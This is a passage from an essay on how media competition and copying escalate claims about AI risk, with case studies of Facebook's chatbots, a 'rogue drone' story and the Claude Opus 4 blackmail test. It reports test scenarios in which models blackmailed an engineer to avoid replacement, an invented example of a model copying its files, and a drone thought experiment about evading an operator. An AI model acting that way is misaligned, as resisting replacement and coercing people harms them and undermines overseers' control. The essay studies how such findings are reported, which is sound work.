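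The two-outlet model can easily include the chance of being caught exaggerating. Suppose an outlet that is caught loses 40 readers on top of the usual 10. If the chance of being caught is more than one in four, the expected loss rises above 20 readers, and both outlets go back to plain headlines.

An outlet that exaggerates a story about AI may have a fairly high chance of getting caught, because the source interview, paper or survey is often public. That chance doesn't deter selective reporting. If an outlet reports a survey's results selectively, a rival can only print the median, which adds context without proving anybody wrong, and events won't settle the matter for years. Gentzkow and Shapiro concede a similar limit in general terms. They expect competition to deter outright distortion and the omission of major facts, but are less sure about subtle spin and material people read for entertainment.

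Competition can also lead outlets to publish alarming claims that are true. In April 2004 CBS had photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, but held them back at the military's request. It broadcast them after learning that The New Yorker was about to publish. Gentzkow and Shapiro explain this effect with a model by the economists Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat. In the model, anyone who wants to suppress a story has to pay every outlet at least what it would earn by being the only one to print it, so silencing ten outlets costs five times as much as silencing two. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company that wanted to keep an employee's warning out of the news.

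The calmer headline is not always the more accurate one. In the 1870s the New York Sun reported, under the headline "The King of Frauds", that members of Congress, mainly Republicans, had taken bribes in the Crédit Mobilier affair. A Republican paper in Philadelphia replied with "The Whole Thing Proven to be False". The Sun was right, and the Republican papers eventually reported as many of the key facts as the Democratic ones, presumably because their readers would have found out anyway.

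Baron is less hopeful about distortions that begin inside the newsroom. In his *Persistent Media Bias*, a news organization can make more money by letting its journalists slant their stories than by supervising them closely. Sceptical readers pay less for slanted news, but competition doesn't drive it out of the market and can increase the bias.

### Readers who get what they expect

Readers may also prefer news that agrees with what they already believe. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) illustrates the consequences with a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper could write "Recession Fears Grow", quote an economist who blames the government, and print a photograph of people queuing for benefits. Another could write "Turnaround in Sight" and quote a cheerful stock market strategist. Neither article contains a false statement, but each cites a respectable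 authority without mentioning that an equally respectable one might disagree. This is the same kind of selection as in the p(doom) example.

In their model, readers dislike both slanted news and news that contradicts their beliefs. The first dislike grows with the square of the report's distance from the facts, and the second with the square of its distance from what readers believe. If *a* is the weight readers put on slant and *b* the weight they put on disagreement, the outlet pleases them most by moving its report a fraction *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the way from the facts to their belief. With equal weights, it moves the report halfway. If an expert puts a risk at 5%, an outlet whose readers expect 25% would then leave them with an impression of 15%, and one whose readers expect 1% would leave them with 3%.

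A second outlet serving the same readers has the same incentives and adopts the same slant, so competition lowers the price of news but doesn't make it more accurate. Where readers disagree with one another, the outlets divide them up and slant toward opposite extremes. Historical evidence supports this. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2014), in *Competition and Ideological Diversity*, found that American households in the early twentieth century preferred like-minded news, and that newspapers used their politics to set themselves apart from competitors.

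Applied to AI, this reasoning predicts more alarming coverage from outlets with worried readers and more dismissive coverage from outlets whose readers find the subject absurd. A study that averaged across all outlets could find no escalation, even if every outlet had become more extreme.

Mullainathan and Shleifer add that someone who read all the outlets could still form an unbiased picture, since the slants would offset one another. Few people have time for that. In *Can Media Pluralism Be Harmful to News Quality?*, Innocenti (2021) models limited attention and finds that, in this case, competition between sources with opposite biases lowers the quality of the information.

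According to Gentzkow and Shapiro, how far competition can correct this kind of slant depends on why readers like agreeable news. Some believe that the outlet they agree with is more accurate, and they may leave if a rival shows that it is not. Others read for amusement or comfort and won't care. In one of their examples, fans of the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh would not have punished him for ignoring Republicans' misdeeds.

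### More outlets, fewer journalists

A new outlet takes attention and revenue from existing ones. *Competition for Attention and News Quality* (Chen and Suen, 2023) presents a model in which new outlets make the news industry as a whole more informative while each existing outlet gets worse. As readers divide their attention, an established outlet gains less from improving its reporting and puts less into it, which gives readers a reason to look elsewhere.

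The best evidence comes from French local newspapers. Cagé (2017), in *Media competition, information provision and political participation*, compared counties where a new paper opened between 1944 and 2014 with similar counties where none did and which had followed the same trends beforehand. After a paper opened, the average number of journalists per newspaper fell substantially, and the papers carried fewer articles and less hard news (news about politics and public affairs). Turnout in local elections also fell. The effects were stronger in counties with homogeneous populations, where the papers presumably had to compete for the same readers, and small in counties with more varied populations.

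The 287 dailies in the sample were modest to begin with. They employed 59 journalists on average and gave about a third of their space to hard news, according to Cagé's *Lessons from new evidence on the consequences of increased media competition*. Cagé did not measure exaggeration, so the link to escalating claims is indirect. A smaller newsroom has less time to read the study behind a press release or call a second expert, and some exaggeration is probably carelessness rather than strategy.

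Evidence from television is mixed. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite comparisons in which local news in the United States was least informative in the most competitive markets. They also cite a study of Sweden, where people became better informed about politics and more politically active after private channels ended the public monopoly.

Readers' knowledge seems to matter too. Liporace (2024), in *4 Things Nobody Tells You About Online News*, models news that depends on advertising and spreads when readers share it. In the model, outlets invest more in quality when their readers already know something about the topic, because informed readers are better at telling which articles deserve sharing. Quality therefore tends to be lowest where people most need the information. Most readers know very little about extinction risk, so they are unlikely to correct poor coverage of it.

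### Pulitzer and Hearst

The best-known case of competition driving newspapers to excess is the 1890s circulation war in New York between Joseph Pulitzer's World and William Randolph Hearst's Journal. Hearst bought the Journal in 1895, priced it at one cent a copy and hired away much of Pulitzer's Sunday staff. Pulitzer responded by cutting his price to a cent. Critics named the papers' style "yellow journalism" after the Yellow Kid, a comic-strip character who appeared in both.

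In February 1898 the American battleship Maine exploded in Havana harbour, killing more than 260 people. Two days later, with the cause still unknown, the Journal announced "Destruction of the War Ship Maine Was the Work of an Enemy", while the World asked "Maine Explosion Caused by Bomb or Torpedo?" Both headlines suggested an attack, but only the Journal stated it as fact. The following month a naval inquiry blamed a mine. In 1976 a team under Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the explosion had probably started inside the ship, perhaps with a fire in a coal bunker.

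Historians dispute how much the rivalry explains. Older accounts held that the two papers pushed the United States into its war with Spain that spring. Many historians now give more weight to Spain's failure to end the rebellion in Cuba and to the calculations of President William McKinley, who showed little sign of taking direction from the Journal. Hearst supposedly told an artist in Cuba, "You furnish the pictures and I'll furnish the war", but the only source is a 1901 memoir, and the historian W. Joseph Campbell argues that Hearst almost certainly never sent the message. Hearst also supported Cuban independence, so the Journal might have campaigned for war even without a rival. Both papers also won readers with low prices, comics and large reporting staffs, so their circulation figures don't isolate the effect of exaggeration.

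A third publisher succeeded through restraint. Adolph Ochs bought the struggling New York Times in 1896 and promoted it as the respectable alternative to both papers. When he cut its price from three cents to one in 1898, its circulation roughly tripled within a year. The lower price helped, but the new readers chose the sober Times even though the Journal also cost a penny.

### When competition escalates claims and when it corrects them

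Competition is most likely to escalate claims about AI when a strong headline draws many readers from one outlet to another and loses little trust. These conditions apply to outlets whose readers arrive through a link, want to be entertained, know little about the subject and won't come back. Escalation is also more likely when outlets compete for the same readers, because outlets with different audiences can take different approaches. Competition is more likely to correct claims when an outlet depends on subscribers who want reliable information, when anyone can look up the original source, and when a rival or critic with an audience has a reason to check it.

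Coverage of AI risk meets some conditions of both kinds. A newspaper that inflates Dario Amodei's 25% into a forecast of extinction risks being caught, because his original remark is on record, but it runs almost no such risk by interviewing only experts with a very high p(doom). Competition therefore probably rewards selecting alarming sources more than exaggerating what they said. This makes the second premise weakest in its usual form, which holds that rival outlets profit by overstating their sources' claims. A firmer conclusion would require measuring how much trust an outlet loses when it runs a strong headline about AI, which nobody has done.

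## How claims change between the source and the headline

Claims about AI have repeatedly reached readers in a form that nobody at the source had stated, even though reporters who misquote a public source risk getting caught. Often no single person exaggerated much, but each writer who passed the claim along left something out.

### Six versions of one finding

Suppose researchers at an AI company run a simulated test 200 times, instructing a model to pursue its goal whatever the consequences. In 12 runs, the model copies its own files to a second server. The table shows how this invented finding changes between the research paper and a television bulletin.

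| Step | Wording | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | "Instructed to pursue its goal at any cost, the model copied its files to a second server in 12 of 200 simulated runs." | – |
| Company post | "In simulated tests, the model sometimes copied itself to another server." | Loses the instruction and the 6% rate |
| First article | "The company's latest model copied itself to another server during testing." | Loses "simulated" and "sometimes" |
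| Headline | "New AI model copies itself to another server" | Loses the test |
| Rewrite by another outlet | "AI tries to escape its creators" | Adds a motive |
| Television bulletin | "Is AI already out of control?" | Suggests a far more severe harm |

Each change benefits someone. The company and its researchers get more attention for a result when its conditions are left out, and some critics suspect that warnings about a product also advertise it. The reporter gets a story that fits in one sentence, and the editor gets a short headline. An outlet that rewrites the story gets an article for a few minutes' work, and a broadcaster gets a thirty-second item. People further along the chain also know less. The rewriter has probably read the first article but not the paper, so even a careful one can't restore the 6% figure that the article left out.

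If a caveat had an 80% chance of surviving each of the five handovers, it would survive all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### Press releases and health news

The early steps from source to headline are best documented in health research. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and with 668 resulting news stories. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it gave readers more direct advice than the article did, made a stronger causal claim from a correlation, or drew conclusions about people that the article had not drawn from its research on animals or cells.

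| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories when the release exaggerated | Share of news stories when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% |

A rough calculation from these rates suggests that 70 to 85% of the exaggerated stories, depending on the type, followed a university press release that already exaggerated. Journalists also added some exaggeration of their own, as the last column shows. Press officers weren't solely responsible for the exaggeration in the releases, because scientists normally help draft and approve them.

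Universities gained little coverage by exaggerating. Among press releases about correlations, 57% of those with an inflated causal claim got news coverage, compared with 50% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a real advantage. Sumner and colleagues found that news outlets differed little in how far they went beyond the press release, which is evidence against blaming exaggeration on a few especially competitive newspapers.

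These results are correlations too. A striking study might independently tempt the press officer and the journalist into the same exaggeration. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a randomized trial with nine British press offices. The offices sent in 312 releases before publication, and the researchers randomly chose which edits to suggest for each. Some releases got wording that matched the strength of the evidence ("may increase" for a correlation), a statement of whether the study could establish a cause, or both. Control releases got only an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

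In the trial, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence in the groups that received suggestions about wording, compared with 52% in the other groups. The main claims in the articles hardly differed. The effect was weak partly because press offices could reject the suggestions, and partly because many releases in the comparison groups were already cautious, so journalists saw similar texts in every group.

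Comparing releases by what they actually contained gives a much larger difference. Headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release did, and 32% when it didn't. This comparison isn't randomized, so the true effect is probably between 4 and 28 percentage points. When a release explained whether the study could show causation, only 20% of news stories did too, far below the 80% in the example above, and almost none did when the release left it out.

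Cautious wording did not seem to reduce the universities' coverage. Journalists covered 55% of the releases both in the groups with wording suggestions and in those without. Press offices can also change their habits, as Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*.

### What carries over to AI

The same mechanism probably applies to AI, since a reporter on deadline will rely on a company's summary before reading a long technical report. The percentages from the health studies don't apply, however. The health researchers used peer-reviewed articles as their baseline, while an AI company often publishes its own report without outside review and writes the announcement too. If the report itself overstates a result, comparing it with the news won't reveal the overstatement. Many claims about extinction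 risk also begin in an interview, a speech or a social media post, without an underlying paper. The health studies also didn't score the probability or date of a forecast.

Artificial tests of AI models most closely resemble animal studies, because a model that misbehaves in a simulated office may not do so in a real one, just as a drug that works in mice may not work in people. In health news, exaggerating what animal studies show about people depended more on the press release than other kinds of exaggeration did. News stories did it 86% of the time when the press release had, and 10% of the time when it hadn't. If AI news works the same way, which nobody appears to have tested, the most useful thing a company could do is put "in a fictional scenario" in the title of its announcement.

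### Copying and news waves

Once the first article is out, other outlets can reproduce it faster than anyone could check it. Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2020), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, analyzed everything that French news media published online in 2013. For a quarter of news stories, the first reproduction appeared in under four minutes. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that only 33% of online content was original.

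Copying a claim word for word doesn't escalate it, but it does make the claim look better supported, because someone who reads it on ten sites may think ten reporters confirmed it. Outlets with original content still tended to attract more readers, so an outlet that copies has a reason to add something of its own. It might call the researchers or just choose a more dramatic angle.

Copying can develop into a news wave, a sudden, lasting surge of coverage of one subject in which outlets build on each other's reports. Vasterman (2018) explains in *From Media Hype to Twitter Storm* how such a wave sustains itself. After a prominent event, editors lower their standards for similar stories and publish incidents they would have ignored a month earlier. Politicians and interest groups respond, and reporters cover their responses as further news. Readers can easily mistake the growing number of reports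 for a growing number of incidents.

Rivalry between reporters starts some waves of news coverage. Vasterman recounts how the reporter Lincoln Steffens, looking back in 1928, took credit for a "crime wave" he had created by trading scoops about robberies with a competitor, Jacob Riis. Other reporters joined in, until Theodore Roosevelt, then president of the police board, put a stop to it. Reporters can create a wave like this without exaggerating, by selecting robberies that newspapers would normally leave out.

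Journalists also follow one another out of uncertainty. Anne Hardy, whose research appears in Vasterman's book, interviewed reporters just after the March 2016 terrorist attacks in Brussels and found that they imitated other newsrooms mainly when they were unsure what to do. Editors who have to judge claims about AI without technical training must often be unsure in the same way. Another study in the book, of about four million articles in the Dutch newspaper De Telegraaf, found no increase in news waves between 1950 and 2014. It covers only one newspaper and ends before the current interest in AI, but it is evidence against the idea that modern competition has made news waves steadily more common.

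Vasterman leaves exaggeration out of his approach to news waves because many social problems, like extinction risk, lack an independent count to compare with the coverage. A wave of AI coverage isn't in itself evidence of escalation, because a thousand articles can all repeat the same modest claim.

*Two Faces of Media Attention*, by the political scientists Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave (2014), uses a stricter concept, the media storm, in which a subject suddenly receives a great deal of coverage and keeps receiving it. A storm continues as long as the subject meets a 20% threshold over a rolling seven-day period. Few stories about AI experiments would qualify. The false versions of the chatbot and drone stories described below spread within days without a full storm.

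### Cascades of true and false warnings

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a similar process in the spread of beliefs through a population. It starts from the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. In an availability cascade, people repeat a claim, which makes it easier to recall and therefore seem more plausible, so more people repeat it.

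In what Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. In a reputational cascade, people go along with a belief to win approval or avoid criticism, whatever they privately think. An editor might run an AI story because several respected newspapers have run it, or because leaving it out would make the outlet look slow.

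A standard model shows why an informational cascade can mislead sensible people. Suppose a rumor about an AI system is as likely to be true as false, and an editor who checks it reaches the right answer two-thirds of the time. The editors decide in turn, and each can see the earlier decisions. When the evidence is evenly balanced, they trust their own check.

If the first two editors publish, the odds that the rumor is true are 2 × 2, or 4 to 1. A third editor whose check suggests it is false should halve those odds to 2 to 1, which still favors publishing. Every later editor reasons the same way and publishes too, so a hundred articles contain no more evidence than the first two checks.

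If the rumor is false, the first two editors both get it wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. If it is true, they both get it right with probability 4/9. If they disagree, the next two editors start again from even odds. A false rumor therefore eventually spreads one time in five, and a true one four times in five. The remaining true rumors fail to spread because two early editors wrongly rejected them and everyone else followed.

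A cascade can spread a sound warning or bury one. Kuran and Sunstein include the American civil rights struggle among their examples, and they credit campaigners with drawing attention to problems the public had long neglected. They also point out that people with good information of their own may resist a cascade. In newsrooms, these people are mostly specialist reporters who have read the original paper.

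### Facebook's negotiating chatbots, 2017

In June 2017 a group at Facebook and Georgia Tech published a method for training chatbots to divide books, hats and balls by negotiating in English. The bots first learned to imitate human negotiators, then practiced for points. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) mentioned in passing that when both bots kept learning during practice, their wording diverged from human language. The bots earned points for a good deal but not for good English. The researchers therefore let only one bot learn at a time and followed every four practice updates with one that trained it to imitate people again.

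Facebook itself was the first to strengthen the claim. Its announcement described the same divergence as the bots having "developed their own language for negotiating". According to Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017), The Atlantic soon picked out what it called "a buried line" in the research and presented it as a glimpse of the future of language. None of these texts described a danger.

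That changed in late July, when IFLScience's *Facebook AIs Develop Their Own Language That No Human Can Understand* (2017) reported that the system was so good at its job that "the plug was pulled". Other outlets went further, and three fact-checking or critical articles quote them: Sneha's *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own Language Unfolded* (2017), The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) and The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017).

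| Date in 2017 | Text | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-June | Research paper | "divergence from human language" |
| 14 June | Facebook's announcement | "developed their own language for negotiating" |
| 14 July | Co.Design, a design magazine | "AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?" |
| 28 July | IFLScience | "the plug was pulled before it could get any further" |
| About 31 July | The Sun | "Are machines taking over?" |
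| About 31 July | Seven News, Australian television | "artificial intelligence emergency" |
| By 2 August | A viral headline | "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language" |

Sneha, writing for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, traced how a story about Facebook's bots passed from one outlet to another. Most Indian outlets took it from the news agency IANS, which cited Tech Times, which linked to the Inquisitr. The Inquisitr, like several other sites, had taken the bots' strange conversation from Co.Design and compared it with Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. But Co.Design had reported that Facebook simply decided to make the bots use plain English.

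The corrections came quickly. On 31 July Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". IANS then distributed an article about his complaint, which Business Standard published as *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible*. Mike Lewis, the paper's lead author, told the fact-checking site Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The Register, which had covered the research in June, explained on 1 August that the researchers had only adjusted the bots so that people could understand them.

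The phrase "shut down" had some basis in fact. Lewis acknowledged that the team had stopped the experiments in which the bots drifted from English, and the Co.Design writer told Sneha that the researchers had probably switched the bots off briefly to reprogram them. The false part was the suggestion that the researchers acted out of fear, which implied that the bots were dangerous, though stopping a program because its output is useless is routine.

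The research paper described no harm, so it had no severity score on the scale of claim strength. The late July rewrites did have one because they hinted at a machine takeover, and the question "Are machines taking over?" also presented the danger as current. Most of this exaggeration happened when outlets rewrote other outlets' articles.

Sneha's timeline documents copying, but it doesn't show that any editor strengthened a headline to beat a rival. Competition is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't easily explain the two weeks between Co.Design's article and the surge. During those weeks, Elon Musk called AI a fundamental risk to civilization and quarreled publicly with Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, which made an old story about Facebook's AI newly interesting.

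A similar story returned in early 2026, when bots on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, appeared to ask for private channels that humans couldn't read. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a headline from a normally sober science site about a "total purge" of humanity. One researcher examined the three most viral screenshots of these requests. Two were linked to people marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that didn't exist. Batra suggested that the bots had probably also learned from the 2017 coverage of his own experiment, so that coverage may have contributed to the posts that alarmed the press in 2026.

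### The "rogue drone", 2023

The drone story was already wrong before any journalist wrote about it. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator's approval for each attack. "We were training it in simulation," he said, according to Verdict, and he added that the drone killed the operator for getting in its way. He said that after the drone was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to control it.

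The society published a summary under the heading "Is Skynet here already?", according to Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone*. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) preserved the key passage, in which "one simulated test saw" the drone attack its operator. A journalist who read that passage had good reason to think the Air Force had run a simulation and observed this result.

Many early reports repeated the claim accurately. PC Gamer, for example, wrote of a simulation and a simulated operator. Others left out the fact that it was simulated, as in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, whose title reads like a report of a real death.

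The Air Force denied on the evening of 1 June that it had conducted any such test, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*. The next day the society added a correction to its summary. Hamilton now said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

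The claim's certainty rose most. Hamilton's talk and the society's summary presented a guess about what a badly designed reward might cause as an observed result. The accurate early reports did not exaggerate what their source said. Headlines that left out the simulation also raised the claim's severity, from no actual harm to a death.

The record contains no evidence that rivalry between outlets caused either change. Haste and the wish not to miss a sensational story may explain why so few reporters called the Air Force first, but this is a presumption. Motherboard helped correct the story by asking the society for comment and receiving the retraction, according to Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*. A similar request before publication would have prevented the error.

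The correction removed the evidence for Hamilton's warning, but readers who then dismissed the whole idea were also mistaken. A system that earns points only for destroying targets can score higher by getting around a person who forbids a strike.

### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test, 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests. In one test, the model acted as an office assistant at a fictional company. Emails revealed that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model's instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

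The model often threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer canceled the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values. Anthropic explained it had designed the scenario to leave only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. When the model had more choices, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as sending pleas to decision-makers.

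TechCrunch's headline that day was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The BBC followed with "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Both articles mentioned the fictional company and the restricted choice, but neither headline did. Someone who saw only the headlines could conclude that the model had blackmailed real engineers, or that it would blackmail anyone who tried to switch it off.

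The headline made the claim sound both more probable and more certain. The 84% figure came from a scenario that the researchers had built to provoke blackmail, and it doesn't measure how often such situations arise in practice. If one in 100,000 real deployments met the same conditions and the model behaved as it had in the test, blackmail would occur in about one in 119,000 deployments. The real figure is unknown, but a present-tense headline that doesn't mention a test suggests that blackmail is far more common than that.

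The system card and the headlines both described blackmail, a harm to one person, so the claim did not become more severe. Journalists also concentrated on the result involving an affair and a threat, though Anthropic had reported many others, most of them much less dramatic.

Here too, rivalry is only presumed. Several outlets published similar headlines within about a day, as one would expect if they were racing each other, copying each other, or independently picking out the most striking passage in the same public document. Telling these explanations apart would require newsroom messages, or headlines that an editor changed after seeing a competitor's.

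No outlet had to retract the story, because the test was real and the central fact was correct. In June 2025, Anthropic ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Anthropic said it knew of no such behavior in real use. The May headlines had therefore made the behavior sound too common in practice and wrongly suggested that it was limited to one company's model.

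## What studies of AI risk coverage have measured

The stories about Facebook's chatbots, the rogue drone and the blackmail test show that outlets sometimes strengthen claims about AI. They can't show how often this happens, because people remember them for their striking headlines. Testing the fourth premise, that coverage of AI risk is growing more extreme, requires content analysis, which counts features of many news texts by fixed coding rules. Several research groups have done this. Some found growing alarm, while others found coverage that was cautious or even favorable to AI.

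### Danger before and after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared AI coverage from the six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022, with coverage from the six months after. It covered 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, the Daily Mail, Fox News and The Times of India, but left out sites that require a subscription. The sample contained 5,846 articles, with 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

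Software then labeled each sentence with semantic frames, which are standard types of situation with roles for the people and things involved. For example, "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" contains the frame "warning", with the artists as speakers. The researchers selected 19 frames related to danger. At least one of these appeared in 37.7% of articles before the launch and in 44.8% after it. The table shows how often seven of these 19 frames occurred per 10,000 frames of any kind.

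| Frame | Before | After | Statistically clear change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 7.6 | 22.8 | Yes |
| Risky situation | 23.7 | 44.3 | Yes |
| Being at risk | 22.5 | 31.1 | Yes |
| Predicament (mostly the word "problem") | 20.0 | 12.2 | Yes |
| Killing | 9.2 | 11.6 | No |
| Destroying | 5.1 | 5.7 | No |
| Catastrophe | 13.3 | 11.9 | No |

Warnings became three times as common, but the share of language about killing, destruction and catastrophe stayed roughly the same. Those three frames come closest to measuring severity, so outlets seem to have reported more warnings without predicting worse harms. However, the counts before the launch were small (25 for destroying, 65 for catastrophe), so a moderate increase could have gone undetected.

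A sentence can contain a danger frame without presenting AI as dangerous, for instance if it describes software that catches fraudsters. Two annotators therefore read 400 of these sentences. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those from before the launch (35% by one annotator's count, 31% by the other's) and about two-thirds of those from after it (64% and 67.5%). Part of the increase came from specific misuses such as email fraud and cheating in exams. The share of threats with no stated harm also roughly doubled.

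The number of AI articles grew much faster than the share that mentioned danger. The sites published an average of 132 AI articles a month before the launch and 842 after it. Articles with a danger frame rose from about 300 in the six months before the launch to about 2,260 in the six months after, and would have reached about 1,900 even if their share had stayed the same. Articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, rose from 15 to 100 but remained at about 1.9% of the total. An ordinary news reader would therefore have come across the idea far more often, even though it was no more common within AI news.

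The mix of outlets changed too. Fox News published only about 1% of its AI articles in the first six months, and the Indian sites increased their coverage roughly tenfold. Because Ryazanov and colleagues pooled the outlets when they compared danger frames, some of the increase may come from outlets that published most of their AI articles later and had always written in a more alarming style. The data also end on 31 May 2023, one day after the one-sentence statement on extinction was released, so they exclude nearly all the coverage that followed.

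### Fear in headlines

In *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), Samuel, Khanna and Sundar of Rutgers University used language models and other software to classify nearly 70,000 AI headlines from Google News, dated November 2020 to February 2024. They judged 39.7% of the headlines negative and about 11% fear-inducing, according to the website Such Science.

Some of the headlines given as examples of fear-inducing coverage are odd. "AI doomsday warnings a distraction from the danger it already poses" argues against the doomsday warnings, and "Americans fear artificial intelligence will steal their jobs" could be an accurate report of an opinion poll. The researchers call the amount of negativity "unreasonable", but that depends on how dangerous AI is, which can't be determined by classifying headlines. They assume that AI is no more dangerous than a mathematics textbook, because any harm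 depends on how people use it. People who worry about AI systems escaping human control would reject that comparison. The later journal version, *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!* (Samuel, Khanna and colleagues, 2025), likewise describes public fear as disproportionate to AI's actual potential.

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, tried to measure "AI anxiety" in headlines, which is more specific than negative emotion. They examined 1,682 headlines from a national and a regional newspaper in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany), over the same twelve months as Ryazanov and colleagues. Their index combines nine features. A headline scores higher if it makes AI the subject of a verb normally used for people, mentions a danger such as an AI uprising, or refers to the future. It also scores higher if it is easy to read,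 uses pronouns, or names few people and places.

After ChatGPT's launch, the index rose by 10.6% overall. It rose by 61.4% in the regional papers but fell by 6.8% in the national ones. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones both before and after the launch, but by a smaller margin after it.

The regional increase is probably smaller than it looks. La Voz de Galicia, which started with the lowest score, published 79 of the roughly 100 regional headlines before the launch but only about a third of those after it. If the regional figure is an average over headlines, this change in the mix of papers would have raised it on its own. Still, La Voz de Galicia's own score rose by 59%, and the scores of three other regional papers rose by 16 to 50%, so the change in mix doesn't explain the whole increase.

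Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that the press over-reports extinction claims, relying mainly on prominent examples. In Freethink she cites a June 2023 TIME cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY", with the letters A and I highlighted. She also cites Roe and Perkins's British study of early 2023, in which only 13% of 671 headlines concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI, though the other 87% were not all negative.

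Her evidence includes a since-deleted post by a Guardian journalist, who wrote that an article on AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as one on the best cases. This is rare evidence that frightening AI stories attract more readers, but it covers only two articles. It also compares the worst cases with the best, while an editor would more often choose between a story about extinction and one about a problem like biased hiring software.

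Weiss-Blatt adds that the mood later shifted from seeing AI as a threat to seeing it as an opportunity. If so, the sense of threat peaked in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with a steady escalation. She also objects that reporters who quote extinction warnings seldom mention the rationalists, a community devoted to better reasoning, or the effective altruists, who try to direct charity to where it does the most good. These two movements have promoted and funded much of the work on the subject. Readers could use that information, but omitting it does not make the warning any stronger.

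### Coverage that favors AI

In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, cites Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues' review of 30 studies. Most of the studies found that news coverage evaluated AI positively and treated it as an economic subject. A 2018 study of British coverage found that nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

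Most of this research predates ChatGPT, and its results are less uniform than the review's conclusion suggests. Ryazanov and colleagues mention one analysis, by Nguyen and Hekman, in which the tone of established and specialist outlets grew gradually more negative during the 2010s, though their coverage could still have been positive on average.

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Three trained graduate students coded each article for 40 features, including whether it gave more weight to AI's benefits or its costs, and they generally agreed well. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%.

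That lead depends on one newspaper, The Wall Street Journal, which supplied 100 of the 208 articles. Benefits dominated in 58% of its articles, compared with 38% at The New York Times and 29% at The Washington Post. If each paper counted equally, the averages would be about 42% for benefits and 40% for costs.

The most common complaint about AI, made in 53% of the articles, was that it didn't work well enough. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The Washington Post published the suggestion that humans "might finally have spawned something we cannot govern", but such statements were rare even there. Grand promises were also rare, and articles more often described AI as a disappointment. Vicsek and colleagues therefore describe the press as cautious about AI but not especially frightened of it.

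Benefits dominated in 71% of articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12% of articles that cited no such person. Some of this gap probably reflects the subject, since a reporter covering a new product will usually call its developers.

Magalhães and Smit examined AI coverage in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that the papers often presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain. All three compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães criticizes journalists for serving the interests of large technology companies by making AI seem inevitable, and argues they should have quoted more people who oppose how companies are introducing it.

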